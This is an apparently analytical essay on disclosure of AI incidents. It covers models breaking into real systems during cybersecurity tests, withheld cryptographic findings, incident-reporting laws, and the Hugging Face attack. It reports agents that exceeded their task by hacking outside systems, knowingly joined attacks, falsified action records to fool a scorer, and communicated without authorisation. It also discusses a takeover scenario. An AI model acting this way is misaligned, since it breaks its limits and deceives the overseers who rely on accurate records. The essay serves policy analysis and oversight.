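But victims don't always notice. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told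 it wasn't.

Anthropic started looking for incidents only after a competitor's bad news, and it found all three within about a day. The evidence had been in its records for up to three months. This is another reason to doubt the assumption of independence. One public incident makes developers more likely to notice and disclose others, so warnings tend to arrive in clusters after long gaps.

Leaks also tend to be late. The New York Times published the employees' story in late September, ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its role. The story added important facts about who had known what, but it wasn't the public's first warning. Together, these three routes make it hard for a company to hide an incident for years, but it could still hide one for a few months.

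### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on. They wrote in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that they had informed the US government first. They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods.

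The developers knew about the weaknesses first, then the US government, which briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. The British agency confirmed that the discovery is real and affects algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). On 2 December, the US National Security Agency had urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards. An attentive outsider could have taken this as a hint, but the public learned the reason three days later, and only in outline.

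The companies told outsiders about the danger but deliberately withheld details needed to understand it fully. Outsiders can still act, because the companies say that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. A bank, for example, can replace encryption that may be vulnerable without knowing how the attack works.

The main argument for withholding the methods is that attackers could use them against every system that still relied on the old algorithms, and replacing those algorithms takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to complete their own switch only in the first half of 2027. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two other attacks in detail. One greatly weakened a proposed digital-signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher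 of its kind. Publishing these carried much less risk because neither affected any system in use.

The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the December findings. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that when an attack fully breaks a scheme, its discoverers can release the code for anyone to run. Subtler attacks are harder to verify and may need human experts even when a computer has checked the proof. Without the code or a proof, the public has to trust the companies and the government agencies they informed.

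Other researchers also can't build on findings they haven't seen. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued in July that AI's new skill at breaking codes had come at a good time, because the world is choosing new algorithms and could test them thoroughly before relying on them. Green was writing about a public capability, and this benefit shrinks if the best results stay private.

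Secrecy may not last either. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third could do the same without announcing it. Outsiders took more than three years to rediscover GCHQ's version of RSA, but they didn't have AI models to help them. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can count on discoveries staying within one country or a few labs (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026).

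Delaying publication of the methods seems justified while the affected algorithms are in wide use. The case for delay would be stronger if the companies committed to a publication date or let independent cryptographers examine the work in confidence.

### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now address incidents and internal models. Signing the code is voluntary and can help companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

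| Rules | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A new office in New York's financial regulator | 72 hours | A yearly report by that office |
| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No routine publication of incident reports |

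If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, SB 53 shortens the deadline to 24 hours and requires the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. The EU code sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

All three sets of rules also cover models that a company uses only internally. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers must plan for the risks of internal use and write reports on their safeguards and the risks that remain. They propose a single report format that would satisfy all three, with the most sensitive information, such as signs of insider threats, going mainly to regulators. California exempts the reports it receives on internal risks and incidents from public-records requests.

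These rules would help most with the third step in the chain, but mainly by informing governments. A regulator could receive every report on time while the public heard nothing for a year. In the example, the public would then still have roughly a 35% chance of getting no warning it understood, although officials who could act would be much better informed.

The deadlines also start only when a developer discovers an incident, so they don't help with incidents that nobody notices, such as Anthropic's between April and July. And they would not have sped up OpenAI's announcement, which came a day after it connected its agents to Hugging Face.

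The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and it is debatable whether it meets the second test. Many of the more than 80 incidents in California's complaint could fall outside the law's definition.

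### When sudden news looks like sudden danger

Within weeks of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. A chart of these incidents by announcement date would show a burst starting in late July, although Anthropic's incidents began in April. People who saw only the announcements could easily conclude that AI had become dangerous in July.

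*Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argues that the July news caused a panic because people accepted the industry's story about how powerful its agents were. Higgins says the agents were poorly restricted and followed a logical path to an outside server, which was neither "cheating" nor "hacking". The criticism of OpenAI's restrictions is fair, and California makes a similar one. But METR found agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway, so poor restrictions are only part of the explanation.

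The cryptography announcement also alarmed people. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), Bitcoin's price fell sharply even though the companies saw no immediate threat to the public and the Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The alarm may have been reasonable. Bitcoin depends on a different kind of cryptography, and investors couldn't rule out a problem with it because the companies hadn't named the affected algorithms.

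Mistaking gradual progress for a sudden jump can lead to bad decisions. Legislators may rush to restrict the one model in the news even though the problem has been building across several companies for months. If the feared disaster doesn't follow, the public may take the next warning less seriously.

Cotra sees the Hugging Face attack as a real and very large step, more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She has in mind a takeover that begins with agents gaining control of the AI company. But she is comparing the attack with incidents that companies had made public. If OpenAI had dozens of unpublished incidents, some may fall between the earlier cheating and the attack, and the step would look smaller to people inside the company. OpenAI's review also suggests a gradual build-up, since it found that unauthorised communication between agents had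 increased during a training run.

Cotra's greater worry is that the public may not get another warning this clear. The agents tried to falsify records of their actions to fool the scorer, and she thinks later ones could hide from human investigators much more effectively if they tried. The chance of noticing an incident would then fall as capability rises. In the example, halving that chance raises the probability of getting no warning that people understand from 35% to 60%, even if AI keeps improving smoothly and causes as many incidents.
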